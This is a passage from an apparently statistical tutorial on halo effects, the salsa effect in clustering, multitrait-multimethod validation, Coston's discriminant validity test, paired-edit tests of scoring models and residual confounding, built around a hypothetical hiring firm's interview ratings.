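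Adding clusters does not help at first. With three, k-means cuts the same line into low, middle and high groups, containing 27, 46 and 27 per cent of applicants. Ding and He's result suggests that three clusters might use two components, but here the second varies too little to be worth using. With four, splitting the middle group by the contrast between technical and people ratings reduces the squared distance by 43.3 per cent, while cutting the average rating into four levels reduces it by 43.1 per cent. The difference is so small that a real sample could favour either split.

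### Level and profile

A case's *level* is its average over all the ratings, and its *profile* is the pattern of highs and lows around that average. The squared distance between two applicants divides exactly into these two parts:

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = 10(mᵢ − mⱼ)² + ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖²

where m is an applicant's average rating and p is the list of ten ratings after subtracting m from each. For two randomly chosen applicants, the squared distance averages 20, of which 9.76 comes from level and 10.24 from profile. Profile contributes slightly more, yet the clusters follow level. Most of the profile part (7.68) is random error spread over eight directions, none of which separates many applicants by itself, while the whole of the level part lies along one.

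Adding more scales can make this worse. If the firm doubled each set to ten scales, the random error in the average would shrink but the halo would dominate just as much, so the average would correlate 0.88 with the halo and still only 0.29 with each trait.

### The salsa effect

Researchers who use latent class analysis call the same pattern the *salsa effect*, because the classes they find are mild, medium and hot versions of one thing instead of groups that differ in kind. In the firm's example, two equally large classes, one 0.66 above the mean on every rating and the other 0.66 below, would produce a correlation of 0.44 between every pair of ratings. The average correlation in the data is 0.43, so two such classes come close to explaining the ratings, although no classes exist.

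A researcher can check for this effect with a profile plot, which places the ratings along the horizontal axis and joins each class's averages with a line. If the classes differ only in level, the lines run roughly parallel. The firm's two clusters would give two flat lines, one 0.56 above the mean and the other 0.56 below it. If the classes have different profiles, the lines cross or the gap between them varies.

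Unfavourable items can hide the pattern. If the form included "careless", the higher cluster would score lower on it and the lines would cross, so the researcher should reverse-score such items before drawing the plot. With yes/no questions, the lines show the proportion answering yes and bunch together where nearly everybody gives the same answer, but if they keep the same order, they still suggest a difference in level.

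OSCTR's *What is LCA* (2025), a short guide to the method, lists this check as a best practice, but few researchers seem to report it. Sorgente and colleagues reviewed 313 latent class analyses in 251 psychology publications and found no mention of the term "salsa effect", though some researchers may have looked for parallel lines without using the term. In fewer than half of the analyses, researchers mentioned whether the classes were interpretable when choosing the best solution.

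Studies of depression show how common the pattern can be. *Data-driven subtypes of major depressive disorder* reviews ten latent class analyses with 3,270 patients in total. Most aimed to find subtypes with different symptoms. The reviewers ranked each study's classes by overall score, and 62 of the 71 significant differences between classes in particular symptoms went in the same direction as overall severity. The ranking partly explains this, because each symptom counts towards the overall score. The nine exceptions all concerned physical symptoms such as fatigue, weight and sleep, and all came from the two largest samples, so there may be a real difference in profile that the smaller studies could not detect.

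The usual statistics do not reveal the problem. *What is associated with openness to integrated sport among school-aged youth* (2026) reports a latent profile analysis of how much disabled young people's activities were limited. The fit index, BIC, improved with each added profile, falling from 31,429 with one profile to 26,922 with six. From four profiles on, however, the extra profiles only divided the same severity scale more finely. This is expected with a continuous trait, because many narrow classes approximate it better than a few wide ones. The researchers kept three profiles and described them as a convenient division of a largely one-dimensional measure.

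High probabilities of class membership also don't show that the classes are distinct groups. In *Age-related differences in the association between executive function and social responsiveness* (2026), a study of autism, an analysis of 184 people produced four classes ranging from low to severe symptoms. The average probability of belonging to the assigned class was between 0.95 and 0.97. Those probabilities assume that four classes exist. They show that the model can place people on a scale of severity with high probability, which it could also do if severity varied smoothly.

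Classes that differ only in level can still be useful. *Data-driven segmentation of type 2 diabetes mellitus patients* (2025) reports a slight salsa effect in its results, which the researchers accepted because they wanted to know how the stage of the disease relates to the use of health care. A hospital may well need to know which patients are worst affected. The researchers would have been wrong only if they had presented stages of one disease as different diseases. Ratings add a further difficulty, because the level may reflect the rater's impression rather than anything about the person.

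### Two clusters of faces

Jones and Kramer (2021), in *Facial first impressions form two clusters representing approach-avoidance*, used photographs of 2,222 American adults, which 1,274 online workers had rated on 14 traits. Eight traits were broadly favourable (emotionally stable, attractive, sociable, confident, caring, responsible, intelligent and trustworthy) and six were unfavourable (boring, aggressive, weird, unhappy, mean and egotistic). Jones and Kramer averaged each face's ratings over the workers, put all the traits on the same scale and clustered the faces using mean shift.

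They chose the radius using the *silhouette*. For a single face, a is its mean distance to the other faces in its own cluster, and b is its mean distance to the faces in the nearest other cluster. The face's silhouette is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, and the average over all faces measures how well the clusters separate. The best radius gave two clusters with an average silhouette of 0.44. K-means also did best with two clusters, at 0.41, and its silhouette fell to 0.26 with three and 0.18 with four. The two methods assigned 93 per cent of the faces to matching clusters.

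Jones and Kramer repeated the analysis on two other sets of photographs, both of White adults and mostly rated on different traits.

| Photographs | Faces | Traits | Silhouette, mean shift | Faces in smaller cluster | Men in smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 2,222 | 14 | 0.44 | 451 (20%) | 371 (82%) |
| Everyday photographs | 1,000 | 13 | 0.24 | 326 (33%) | 227 (70%) |
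| Neutral expressions | 100 | 100 | 0.23 | 19 (19%) | 11 (58%) |

In the main set, 29 per cent of the men's faces fell into the smaller cluster, compared with 8 per cent of the women's. Sex did not explain the whole division, because Jones and Kramer also found two clusters when they analysed men and women separately.

Raters saw the faces in the smaller cluster as meaner, more aggressive and unhappier, and as less caring, sociable and trustworthy. Jones and Kramer calculated the "cluster axis", the combination of the 14 ratings that best separates the clusters. It correlated 0.99 with the first principal component, which earlier researchers had interpreted as a general positive or negative evaluation, and only 0.10 with the second, which they had interpreted as dominance. The clusters therefore divide the faces almost entirely by how favourable the overall impression was.

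It is less clear that there are two separate groups of impressions. The firm's ten ratings contain no groups, yet splitting them into two clusters would give an axis that correlates 1.00 with the first component and a silhouette of about 0.24, much the same as in the two smaller sets of photographs. The 0.44 is higher, but a single bell curve cut in half has a silhouette of about 0.55, so ratings that depend heavily on one overall impression could reach 0.44 without any gap between the clusters. A silhouette also can't be calculated for a single cluster, so choosing the radius by silhouette could never have shown that there was only one. The clusters' unequal sizes do suggest that the impressions are lopsided, with a minority of faces that people strongly disliked. That minority might be a separate group or the long tail of a continuous distribution. The section on what a cluster stands for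 covers the kind of tests needed to decide between the two.

Jones and Kramer also tested whether a model could predict a face's cluster from appearance alone. On faces kept out of training, a model trained on the positions of 77 points on each face had an AUC of 0.91, one trained on the image's colours 0.87, and one trained on the output of a face-recognition network 0.77. Accuracy was 75 to 84 per cent, but this is less informative because putting every face in the larger cluster would be 80 per cent accurate. Faces predicted to be in the smaller cluster looked unhappier, more aggressive, more masculine and somewhat older, while typical faces in the larger one were smiling and more feminine.

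They reasoned that clusters that did not reflect differences in appearance would probably be statistical artefacts. Passing this test shows that the ratings contain more than noise, but not that the clusters are distinct. The raters saw only photographs, so their impressions had to come from something in the photographs. A model could also predict from appearance whether a face was rated above or below the median for trustworthiness, even though those two halves aren't natural groups.

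In the final experiments, new participants responded to the 50 faces nearest the centre of each cluster. In one task, 59 people saw each face for a tenth of a second and chose whether to approach or avoid the person. The odds of choosing "avoid" were about twice as high for faces from the smaller cluster (odds ratio 2.08, 95 per cent interval 1.43 to 3.11). In the other task, 57 people saw pairs of faces, one from each cluster, and clicked on one, which then grew larger. The odds of choosing the face from the smaller cluster were 0.28, or about 22 times in 100. The clusters therefore predict how other people react to the faces, even when those people aren't asked about traits. Because the experiments left out faces near the boundary between clusters, they can't show whether reactions change abruptly or gradually there.

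### People's impressions and kinds of people

Jones and Kramer conclude that the many impressions people form of a face come down in practice to whether to approach or avoid someone. This is a claim about perception, so the halo is what they want to study, and the ratings are direct evidence of it. Their results support the importance of this single dimension well, even if the faces vary along it continuously. They acknowledge that they averaged the ratings over many people, so individual raters may not divide faces in the same way, and that most of the faces were White.

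The clusters are not evidence of two kinds of person, because nobody measured how aggressive or trustworthy the people in the photographs were. A security company that clustered visitors' faces in this way might label the smaller group "high risk" and find that more than four fifths of it were men. The label would be based on expressions and features that strangers dislike, and a visitor might change groups by smiling.

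It is easy to name a cluster as though the ratings measured the trait itself. In *Superficial Data Analysis*, O'Connor and Biewald (2009) used data from their website FaceStat, where people uploaded photographs and strangers judged them. They ran k-means on tens of thousands of faces with about 20 attributes each, describing this as a search for the typical "types of people" in the data. Their clusters included young, attractive women, older men, and one they labelled "Unattractive, unintelligent men". The intelligence score was strangers' average answer to a question about how smart the person looked.

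These clusters differed in more than rating level, because the attributes included sex and age as well as judgements of character. A clustering can use only the differences its features record, and an attribute such as sex can help create a division that then looks like a discovery. O'Connor and Biewald warned that it was hard to tell whether the clusters were "real", and they drew conclusions about the stereotypes people hold.

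### Subtracting each case's mean

If level dominates the clusters, the obvious remedy is to remove it. The firm calculates each applicant's average over the ten ratings, subtracts it from every rating and clusters what is left. For a technical rating in the example, this leaves

(0.6H + 0.4A + e) − (0.6H + 0.2A + 0.2B + ē) = 0.2A − 0.2B + e − ē

where ē is the applicant's average error. The halo disappears completely, because it affected all ten ratings equally. The largest component is now the contrast with an eigenvalue of 1.28, and a split into two clusters follows it.

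| | Technical ratings | People ratings |
|---|---|---|
| **Original ratings** | | |
| Higher cluster | +0.56 | +0.56 |
| Lower cluster | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| **After subtracting each applicant's mean** | | |
| "Technical" cluster | +0.29 | −0.29 |
| "People" cluster | −0.29 | +0.29 |

The lines on a profile plot would now cross. The contrast correlates 0.56 with technical skill, −0.56 with skill with people and zero with the halo. This pattern was already in the ratings, but k-means did not find it before the subtraction. The applicants still form one cloud, so the new clusters are no more separate than the old ones, but they do reflect the applicants' skills.

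The clusters show each applicant's relative strength. Someone who is excellent at both kinds of work has the same expected profile as someone who is bad at both, since A − B is zero for each. The firm could use these clusters to decide whether a recruit should start in scheduling or at the customer desk, but not to decide whom to hire.

Subtraction works this well only if the halo affects every rating equally. Suppose the halo has a weight of 0.7 in the technical ratings and 0.5 in the people ratings. The difference between the two sets then still correlates 0.27 with the halo, and the "technical" cluster will contain too many applicants who made a good impression. Items on which a high score is unfavourable cause a bigger problem. In Jones and Kramer's data, a face that made a bad impression scored low on eight traits and high on six, so the halo would largely cancel out of its average score.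 Subtracting that average would leave most of the halo in place unless the researcher first reverse-scored the six traits.

After the subtraction, each applicant's ratings also have to add up to zero, which creates negative correlations between them. If the ratings are otherwise unrelated, the correlation between any two is −0.11 with ten ratings and −0.50 with three. A researcher using a short form might therefore find that people strong in one respect are weak in another, when the subtraction produced the trade-off.

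The more serious objection is that the trait the firm wants may be general too. Go back to the rating equation used for the competence score, and suppose that it describes all ten scales on the form, each with its own error:

rating = 0.6T + 0.5U + e

Competence (T) and confidence (U) now both raise every rating. The average contains 0.6T + 0.5U, so subtracting it removes both and leaves only e − ē. An applicant's level correlated 0.83 with competence before the subtraction, but nothing in the remaining data correlates with it, so any clusters the algorithm returns are patterns in random error.

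The firm cannot tell from the ratings alone which of these situations it is in, just as it cannot tell true halo from illusory halo. It can subtract the mean to see how much a clustering depends on level, but it needs an outside measure, such as the trial weeks, to find out what the level consists of.

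## Testing whether a trained model predicts the wrong trait

The firm's model can predict held-out interview scores well by recognising either competence or confidence. To find out which it has learned, the firm needs something besides the ratings. The table lists four tests, starting with the one that needs the best data.

| Test | What the firm needs |
|---|---|
| Compare applicants who have the same score | A reference measure for some applicants, and a measure of confidence |
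| Build a multitrait-multimethod matrix | Competence and confidence, each measured by two methods |
| Compare how well the score predicts wanted and unwanted outcomes | Recorded proxies for success, and a record of the unwanted trait |
| Edit the inputs in pairs | Inputs that someone can edit, but no outcomes |

### Comparing applicants with the same score

The model from the earlier example learned from interview ratings and has two features, a short written test and a software measure of confidence. Its score correlates 0.48 with competence and 0.91 with confidence, but the firm can't observe the correlation with competence. The firm has trial results for 100 applicants, and half the variance in those results is random error. The score will therefore correlate only about 0.34 with them (0.48 × √0.5), with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.15 to 0.50.

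Comparing 0.34 with 0.91 exaggerates the problem, because the software measures confidence without error, while the trial week is a noisy measure of competence. Dividing 0.34 by the square root of the trial's reliability corrects for this noise and recovers 0.48. The firm could estimate that reliability by asking some applicants to do two trial weeks.

Even the corrected figures don't show that the ratings caused the problem. If the written test had a reliability of only 0.1, a model trained on competence itself would correlate 0.72 with confidence and 0.42 with competence, because much of its information would be about confidence.

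It is more informative to compare applicants who have the same score but differ in confidence, much as Obermeyer's team compared equally scored patients. If the ratings had no systematic error and the model had learned them well, knowing someone's confidence would add nothing to the score as a guide to the trial result. But this model's score is 0.6 times the best estimate of competence, plus 0.5U, so

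expected competence = (score − 0.5U) / 0.6 = 1.67 × score − 0.83U

Among applicants with the same score, competence falls by 0.83 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in confidence. The firm can estimate this figure by regressing trial results on both score and confidence. With 100 trials, the estimate's standard error would be about 0.32, so the firm would detect the problem about three times in four. A positive figure, such as the +0.22 expected for the model trained on the written test alone, would mean that the model gives confidence too little weight.

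The firm might instead convert each score into a predicted trial result and compare the average errors of the more and less confident halves. This test is much weaker because the gap between the halves would be only 0.22 standard deviations of competence, with a standard error of 0.27. Most high scorers are confident and do worse in the trial than their scores imply, so the conversion lowers their predicted results and hides much of the error.

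Neither check works if the reference measure has the same fault as the ratings. If the supervisors who marked the trial also added half a point for each standard deviation of confidence, the 0.83 would shrink to 0.33. Counting correctly packed orders would be safer than asking supervisors for their opinion.

### A multitrait-multimethod matrix that fails

When no measure is good enough to serve as a reference, researchers can look at how several imperfect ones agree. Campbell and Fiske proposed the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*, a table of the correlations among two or more traits, each measured by the same two or more methods. If researchers use only one method, a high correlation between two traits could come from the traits or from the method.

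For the firm, the traits are competence and confidence. One method is the application, which supplies the model's competence score and the software's confidence measure. The other is the trial week, which supplies the trial result and a rating of the applicant's confidence by temporary colleagues, with a reliability of 0.6. If the two trial measures have independent errors, the matrix looks like this:

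| | Model's competence score | Software's confidence measure | Trial result | Colleagues' confidence rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's competence score | (0.88) | | | |
| Software's confidence measure | 0.91 | (1.00) | | |
| Trial result | **0.34** | 0.21 | (0.50) | |
| Colleagues' confidence rating | 0.71 | **0.77** | 0.16 | (0.60) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and the bold figures are validity values, which measure how well two methods agree about the same trait. Campbell and Fiske give four criteria for reading a table like this.

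1. The validity values should be clearly above zero. Both are.
2. Each validity value should exceed the correlations in its row and column between measures that share neither trait nor method. The 0.34 exceeds 0.21 but falls well short of 0.71. The model's "competence" score agrees better with colleagues' opinions of an applicant's confidence than with the applicant's work.
3. A measure should correlate more highly with another measure of its own trait than with a different trait measured by the same method. The model's score fails again, with 0.34 against 0.91.
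4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations whichever method measures them. With two traits there is only one correlation per method (0.91 and 0.16), so there is no pattern to compare. The firm would need at least three traits.

The software's confidence measure also fails the third criterion, with 0.77 against 0.91, even though it measures confidence perfectly. A failed comparison does not show which measure is faulty. The 0.71 suggests that the competence score is the faulty one here, because a good measure of competence should not agree so closely with colleagues' ratings of confidence.

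Random error can distort these comparisons, because an unreliable measure correlates weakly with everything. Correcting for the errors in the trial measures raises the correlations from 0.34 to 0.48 and from 0.71 to 0.91, so the model still fails. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) build this correction into the method in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*. They use several questions for each combination of trait and method, estimate the correlations between the underlying quantities, and calculate a standard error for each of Campbell and Fiske's comparisons. Other statistical models are designed to go further and split every measure into a trait part and a method part, but Marsh and colleagues report that the best known of these often produces impossible results, such as negative variances, even on simulated data that fit its assumptions.

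Ratings of people can do very badly on these criteria. Campbell and Fiske reprint a 1934 correlation matrix for schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and "school drive", measured by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, almost as high as the ratings' reliabilities of 0.74 to 0.89. The two methods' measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16, partly because the word-association test had reliabilities of just 0.28 to 0.42. But anyone who saw only the classmates' ratings would have thought them reliable and had no reason to doubt that they measured four traits.

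### Automated interviews and AI benchmarks

In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) tested models much like the firm's. They trained models to score personality from the words, voices and facial expressions in 1,073 mock video interviews. Models trained on interviewers' ratings showed consistent convergent and discriminant relations when applied to interviews with different questions. Models trained on applicants' self-ratings showed little evidence of validity.

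The models could reproduce the interviewers' impressions more easily than the applicants' views of themselves. Hickman and colleagues expected this because the interviewers judged personality from the same videos that the models analysed. This advantage doesn't show that the interviewers' ratings were closer to the truth. The models trained on those ratings also predicted academic outcomes, which is better evidence because it comes from outside the interview.

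The margin between convergent and discriminant correlations can be small. *Psychometric properties of automated video interview competency assessments* reports an average convergent correlation of 0.66 and an average discriminant correlation of 0.58. A firm that saw only the 0.66 might overestimate how well the scores distinguish one competency from another.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to benchmarks, the sets of test questions that developers use to evaluate AI models. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Some benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. Rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a measure of social bias, correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias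 benchmarks. Developers often report it as their only measure of bias, so a model may appear less biased because it reasons better.

Desai and colleagues had no validated benchmark to use as a standard. If two bias benchmarks disagree, one may be faulty, or they may define bias differently. This limits what a matrix can show when every measure in it is a proxy.

### A test that needs only proxies

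Many organisations can't build such a matrix. A law school can't observe which applicants would thrive there, but it records students' grades and exam results, and it may know their gender and race. Coston (2026) offers a test for this situation in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. She calls the reasonable stand-ins for success "permissible proxies". An "impermissible proxy" is something the model should not be predicting, such as race, or anxiety when the model is meant to diagnose depression. A model passes if it predicts the permissible proxies significantly better than the impermissible one. The test requires yes/no outcomes and works as follows.

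1. **Calibrate the score separately for each outcome.** Using a set of cases kept aside for the purpose, fit a curve that turns the model's score into a probability of that outcome: P(outcome) = 1 / (1 + exp(A × score + B)). A and B differ from outcome to outcome, so the same score gives one probability that a student will pass the bar exam and another that the student is a woman. This is called *Platt scaling*.
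2. **Calculate the losses.** On a fresh set of cases, measure how wrong each probability was. Coston's main analysis uses log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and 2.30 if it was 0.1.
3. **Compare the losses within each person.** Subtract the loss on the permissible proxy from the loss on the impermissible one. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks these differences by size, then shows whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones by more than chance would explain. If there are several permissible proxies, rank all the losses for each person, average the impermissible proxy's rank, and compare this with the averages obtained by shuffling the outcomes within each person.
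4. **Correct for multiple tests.** With four tests and a 5 per cent error rate, Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first that is too large.

The null hypothesis is that the model predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as a permissible one. The model therefore passes only if there is evidence that it predicts the permissible one better. Requiring this evidence is unusual, but it seems right for this kind of check.

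The version of the test for several proxies is more lenient than Coston's definition, which requires a model to predict *every* permissible proxy better than the impermissible one. The test uses only the impermissible proxy's average rank. Suppose there are three permissible proxies and the impermissible one always ranks third out of four. Its average rank is 3, above the 2.5 expected by chance, so the model passes even though it predicts one permissible proxy worse than the impermissible one.

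### The law-school results

Coston applied the test to data from the Law School Admission Council. She trained a logistic regression to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median, using admission test scores and undergraduate grades. She also trained two models with LAFTR, which trains a second network (the adversary) to recover a sensitive trait from the information the model uses, and trains the model to make this as hard as possible. One adversary was trained to recover race and the other gender. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, cumulative grades and passing the bar exam.

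The table gives each model's correlations with the outcomes and the results of the four tests she planned.

| Model | First-year grades | Cumulative grades | Bar exam | Race | Gender | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.00 | Passes for gender, inconclusive for race |
| Race adversary | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.10 | −0.01 | Inconclusive for race |
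| Gender adversary | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.00 | Passes for gender |

The logistic regression predicted gender worst of the four outcomes for 45.7 per cent of students and best for 2.4 per cent. It predicted race best for 91 per cent.

The race-adversary model correlates less with race than with any of the permissible proxies, so anyone relying on correlations would approve it. Surprisingly, its p-value for race was close to 1. Without the separate calibration, both this model and the logistic regression would have passed for race. They were trained to predict an outcome that half the students have, so their raw predictions were far from the 93 per cent of students recorded as White.

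That 93 per cent also casts doubt on the result. Suppose the score were a random number. After calibration, everyone would get a 93 per cent chance of being White and a 50 per cent chance of above-median grades. The average log loss would be about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades. The random number would therefore appear to predict race much better than grades and fail the test, although it contains no information about either.

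Coston presents separate calibration as a way to keep base rates from distorting the comparison, but lopsided outcomes still have this advantage. In one of her additional tests, about 8 per cent of applicants were in the highest category of family income, and the logistic regression could barely identify them (an AUC of 0.54, against 0.65 for cumulative grades). Yet its loss was lower for income than for grades in 92 per cent of cases, almost exactly the share of applicants outside the top income category.

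The AUC does not give lopsided outcomes this advantage. For the logistic regression, the AUC was 0.89 for race and between 0.63 and 0.76 for the permissible proxies, so the concern about race is well founded. For the race-adversary model, it was 0.64 for race and 0.60, 0.62 and 0.65 for the permissible proxies. That model predicts race about as well as it predicts success, which is much less alarming than a p-value near 1 suggests. The data are also missing some records, particularly for non-White applicants. Anyone using the test on a lopsided outcome should probably measure how much the score reduces the loss compared with giving everyone the same probability.

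### The recidivism case

Coston also tested COMPAS, the commercial risk score, on defendants from Broward County, Florida. The permissible proxy was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. She included age because earlier work had found that such scores depend heavily on age and past offences. She wanted to know whether COMPAS does more than flag young people.

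The score did not pass for either age or race. The p-value for age was close to 1. For race it was 0.0255, just above Holm's threshold of 0.025, and an appendix reports a pass for what appears to be the same comparison. Such a borderline result should not decide whether a court uses a score. Base rates may also partly explain the age result, since probably fewer than a third of the defendants were under 25. By AUC, the score predicted re-arrest (0.70), youth (0.69) and race (0.68) almost equally well.

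A clear pass would not have settled much either, because a model could predict re-arrest better than it predicts race and still be learning whom the police watch most closely. The test can rule out one fault, but only if someone has chosen reasonable permissible proxies.

### Why an inconclusive result does not prove failure

The test limits false passes to 5 per cent but puts no limit on how often a good model fails to pass. Suppose that half of the models an agency tests are sound, and that with its small sample a sound model passes only 40 per cent of the time. An unsound model gets an inconclusive result 95 per cent of the time and a sound one 60 per cent, so among the inconclusive results

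0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61 per cent

come from unsound models. If a larger sample let 90 per cent of sound models pass, the figure would be 90 per cent. Coston therefore recommends collecting more data first, and then re-examining the choice of target and label if the result persists. She warns against adjusting the model until it passes.

An inconclusive result can still indicate whether more data would help. A p-value of 0.0255 suggests that the model may predict the permissible proxy better and that more data could show it. When the p-value is close to 1, the losses suggest that the model predicts the permissible proxy worse, and more data from the same population will probably not help.

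A sound model can also fail, however large the sample. In the example with a very poor written test, a model trained on competence itself would fail because it correlated more with confidence than with competence. Confidence was easier to predict from the model's features. This failure is a good reason to find better features, but it isn't evidence that the label is contaminated.

### Changing only the cues to confidence

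If the firm can edit the model's input, it can test how confidence affects the model's score without knowing anyone's competence. It makes a second version of a transcript that differs only in how confident the applicant sounds, then compares the two scores. Researchers call this a *paired-edit* or *correspondence* test. The beauty-filter experiment applied the same idea to human raters, and Isley and colleagues applied it to a model using rewritten admissions essays.

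Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the quantity to measure for reward models, which learn from people's judgements of answers and then score a language model's outputs. For the firm it would be

average effect = E[score of confident version − score of reserved version]

where the two versions are identical in every other respect. Simply comparing the scores of confident and reserved applicants would not measure this. As Reber and colleagues point out, if negative reviews in a collection also contain more typing errors, a model that responds only to typing errors will appear to dislike negativity.

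The average can depend on which cases the researcher includes. Reserved applicants may gain more points from sounding confident than confident applicants lose from sounding reserved. The firm should report both figures if it worries mainly about reserved applicants.

#### When the edit changes something else

Language models can easily produce thousands of edited versions of a text, but they rarely change just one thing. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos while changing a text's sentiment. One of its rewritten film reviews called the film the best, but still said that the writer had kindly given it a 2 instead of a 1. A scoring model might give that review a lower score because of the contradiction rather than the sentiment.

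One remedy is to rewrite the text twice. When a model rewrites a text to sound more confident, the tone might add 0.5 to the score, but the model might also tidy the grammar, which adds another 0.3.

| Comparison | Reserved original | Confident original |
|---|---|---|
| Original and one rewrite | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 |
| First rewrite and a rewrite of it back to the original tone | 0.5 | 0.5 |

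If four fifths of the originals are reserved, comparing each original with a single rewrite gives an average of 0.68 instead of 0.5. In the second row, both versions have tidy grammar, so the effect of grammar cancels out. Reber and colleagues prove that this method works if the side effects are the same in both directions of rewriting and simply add to the score.

Neither condition is reliable when an edit changes competence as well as confidence. A language model asked to make an answer sound more confident may change "I helped with the new rota" to "I designed the new rota", which describes a more competent person. If that change adds 0.2 to the score, and the rewrite back to a reserved tone removes it again, the double rewrite gives 0.7 as the effect of confidence, even though 0.2 of that comes from competence. The estimate can also be too low, for example if the confident version deletes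 a sensible admission of doubt.

To catch this, the firm could ask people who know the work to compare the facts in each pair without seeing the scores, and discard pairs whose facts differ. It could also make narrower edits, such as altering the pitch and speed of a recording to change how confident someone sounds without changing the words. The result would then apply only to pitch and speed.

Even a perfect edit measures only how much a trait changes the model's score, not whether that change is justified. For the firm's model, it would show that one more standard deviation of confidence raises the score by 0.63, but not how much of that increase comes from the interviewers' bonus for confidence. To find out, the firm needs data from the trial weeks or an outside estimate of how closely confidence and competence are related.

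### Why controlling for confidence often leaves it in

Researchers often try to rule out an unwanted trait by "controlling for" it, usually by adding a measure of it to a regression. This is unreliable unless the measure is almost perfect. A score that still predicts competence after controlling for an imperfect measure of confidence may reflect nothing besides confidence.

Suppose a supplier sells the firm a score that is nothing but confidence. Since confidence correlates 0.30 with competence, so does the score, and the connection runs entirely through confidence. The firm controls for confidence using a short questionnaire with a reliability of 0.5. The questionnaire correlates 0.71 (√0.5) with the score and 0.21 (0.30 × 0.71) with competence. The correlation that remains between competence and the score is

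(0.30 − 0.21 × 0.71) / √((1 − 0.21²)(1 − 0.71²)) = 0.15 / 0.69 = 0.22

Controlling for the questionnaire should reduce the correlation between the score and competence to zero, but most of it remains. The questionnaire captures only part of the difference in confidence between applicants, and the regression attributes the rest to the score. With a reliability of 0.8, which many psychologists would accept, a correlation of 0.14 would remain, and even a reliability of 0.9 would leave 0.10. The figures depend on the case. If competence and the score each correlated 0.55 with confidence and were otherwise unrelated, their correlation would also be 0.30, and controlling for the original questionnaire would leave 0.18.

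Epidemiologists call this *residual confounding*. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate it with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise on hot days. Over 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 92 per cent of 10,000 repeated simulations, the correlation was still statistically significant after controlling for the ratings.

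More data makes the mistake more likely, because the leftover correlation is real and is easier to detect in a larger sample. One of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples has 3,000 people, correlations of 0.3 between the variables and an intended error rate of 5 per cent. A researcher would wrongly find a separate contribution 16 per cent of the time if the measures had a reliability of 0.8, and 48 per cent of the time if it were 0.4. Claims to have controlled for something therefore deserve some suspicion. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* notes that researchers often make such claims when they have not controlled for it.

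The same weakness affects the comparison of applicants with equal scores. If the firm measured confidence with the questionnaire instead of the software, the 0.83 fall in competence would shrink to about 0.12, and the firm would usually miss it with 100 trials. An unreliable measure of confidence can therefore make a worthless score look informative or hide contamination in a score.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat each trait as an unobserved quantity and include the measurement error explicitly. If the firm asks several questions about confidence, it can estimate the error from how well the answers agree. In the example where 0.18 remained, the questionnaire correlated 0.39 with both competence and the score. Correcting for the questionnaire's reliability raises both correlations to 0.55. Their product is 0.30, so confidence accounts for the whole correlation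 between competence and the score.

If the firm has only one question, it has to assume a reliability and check whether its conclusion holds at other plausible values. Westfall and Yarkoni did this for two similar personality scales, neuroticism and emotionality, as predictors of illegal drug use. Each scale significantly predicted drug use after controlling for the other, as long as they assumed reliabilities of at least 0.5, which they considered reasonable given earlier research.

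## Testing what a cluster stands for

The firm can't check a clustering against held-out labels, because it never gave the algorithm any. K-means found two clusters in the ten ratings that share a halo, and the firm would call the higher-rated cluster "strong candidates". That name implies three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Are there separate groups of applicants at all? | A comparison with simulated data that contain only one group |
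| Recurrence | Would the same clusters appear again? | New applicants and new interviewers |
| Meaning | What do the clusters track? | Measures that the clustering did not use |

Showing that the clusters recur does not establish the other two claims. The applicants in that example vary continuously, yet k-means would find nearly the same two clusters in every large sample.

### Comparing the clusters with a single group

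The firm can find out by simulation how well its clusters would separate if there were only one group.

1. Cluster the real ratings and record a measure of how well the clusters separate, such as the silhouette.
2. Calculate the means, variances and correlations of the ten ratings, and draw an artificial sample of the same size from one multivariate normal distribution that has them.
3. Cluster the artificial sample in exactly the same way. If the firm tried two to six clusters and kept the best, it must do that here too.
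4. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial samples that separate at least as well as the real one.

In the ten-rating example, the real data and a typical simulated dataset would both have a silhouette of about 0.24, so the firm would have no evidence of separate groups.

A high p-value doesn't prove that there is only one group. Two equally large, normally distributed groups with the same spread produce two peaks on a scale only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. If the means are closer than that, a small sample may not reveal the two groups.

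A low p-value shows only that the ratings don't come from one normal distribution. If interviewers give mostly 8s and 9s, with a long tail of low marks, the skewed ratings could produce a low p-value even if they contain no groups. The firm can allow for this by replacing each simulated value with the real rating of the same rank, so that every scale keeps its actual distribution. The face ratings that Jones and Kramer clustered would need this version because they include a disliked minority. This test is stricter, though, since if two real groups gave every scale two peaks, the simulated scales would also have two peaks.

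### New applicants and new interviewers

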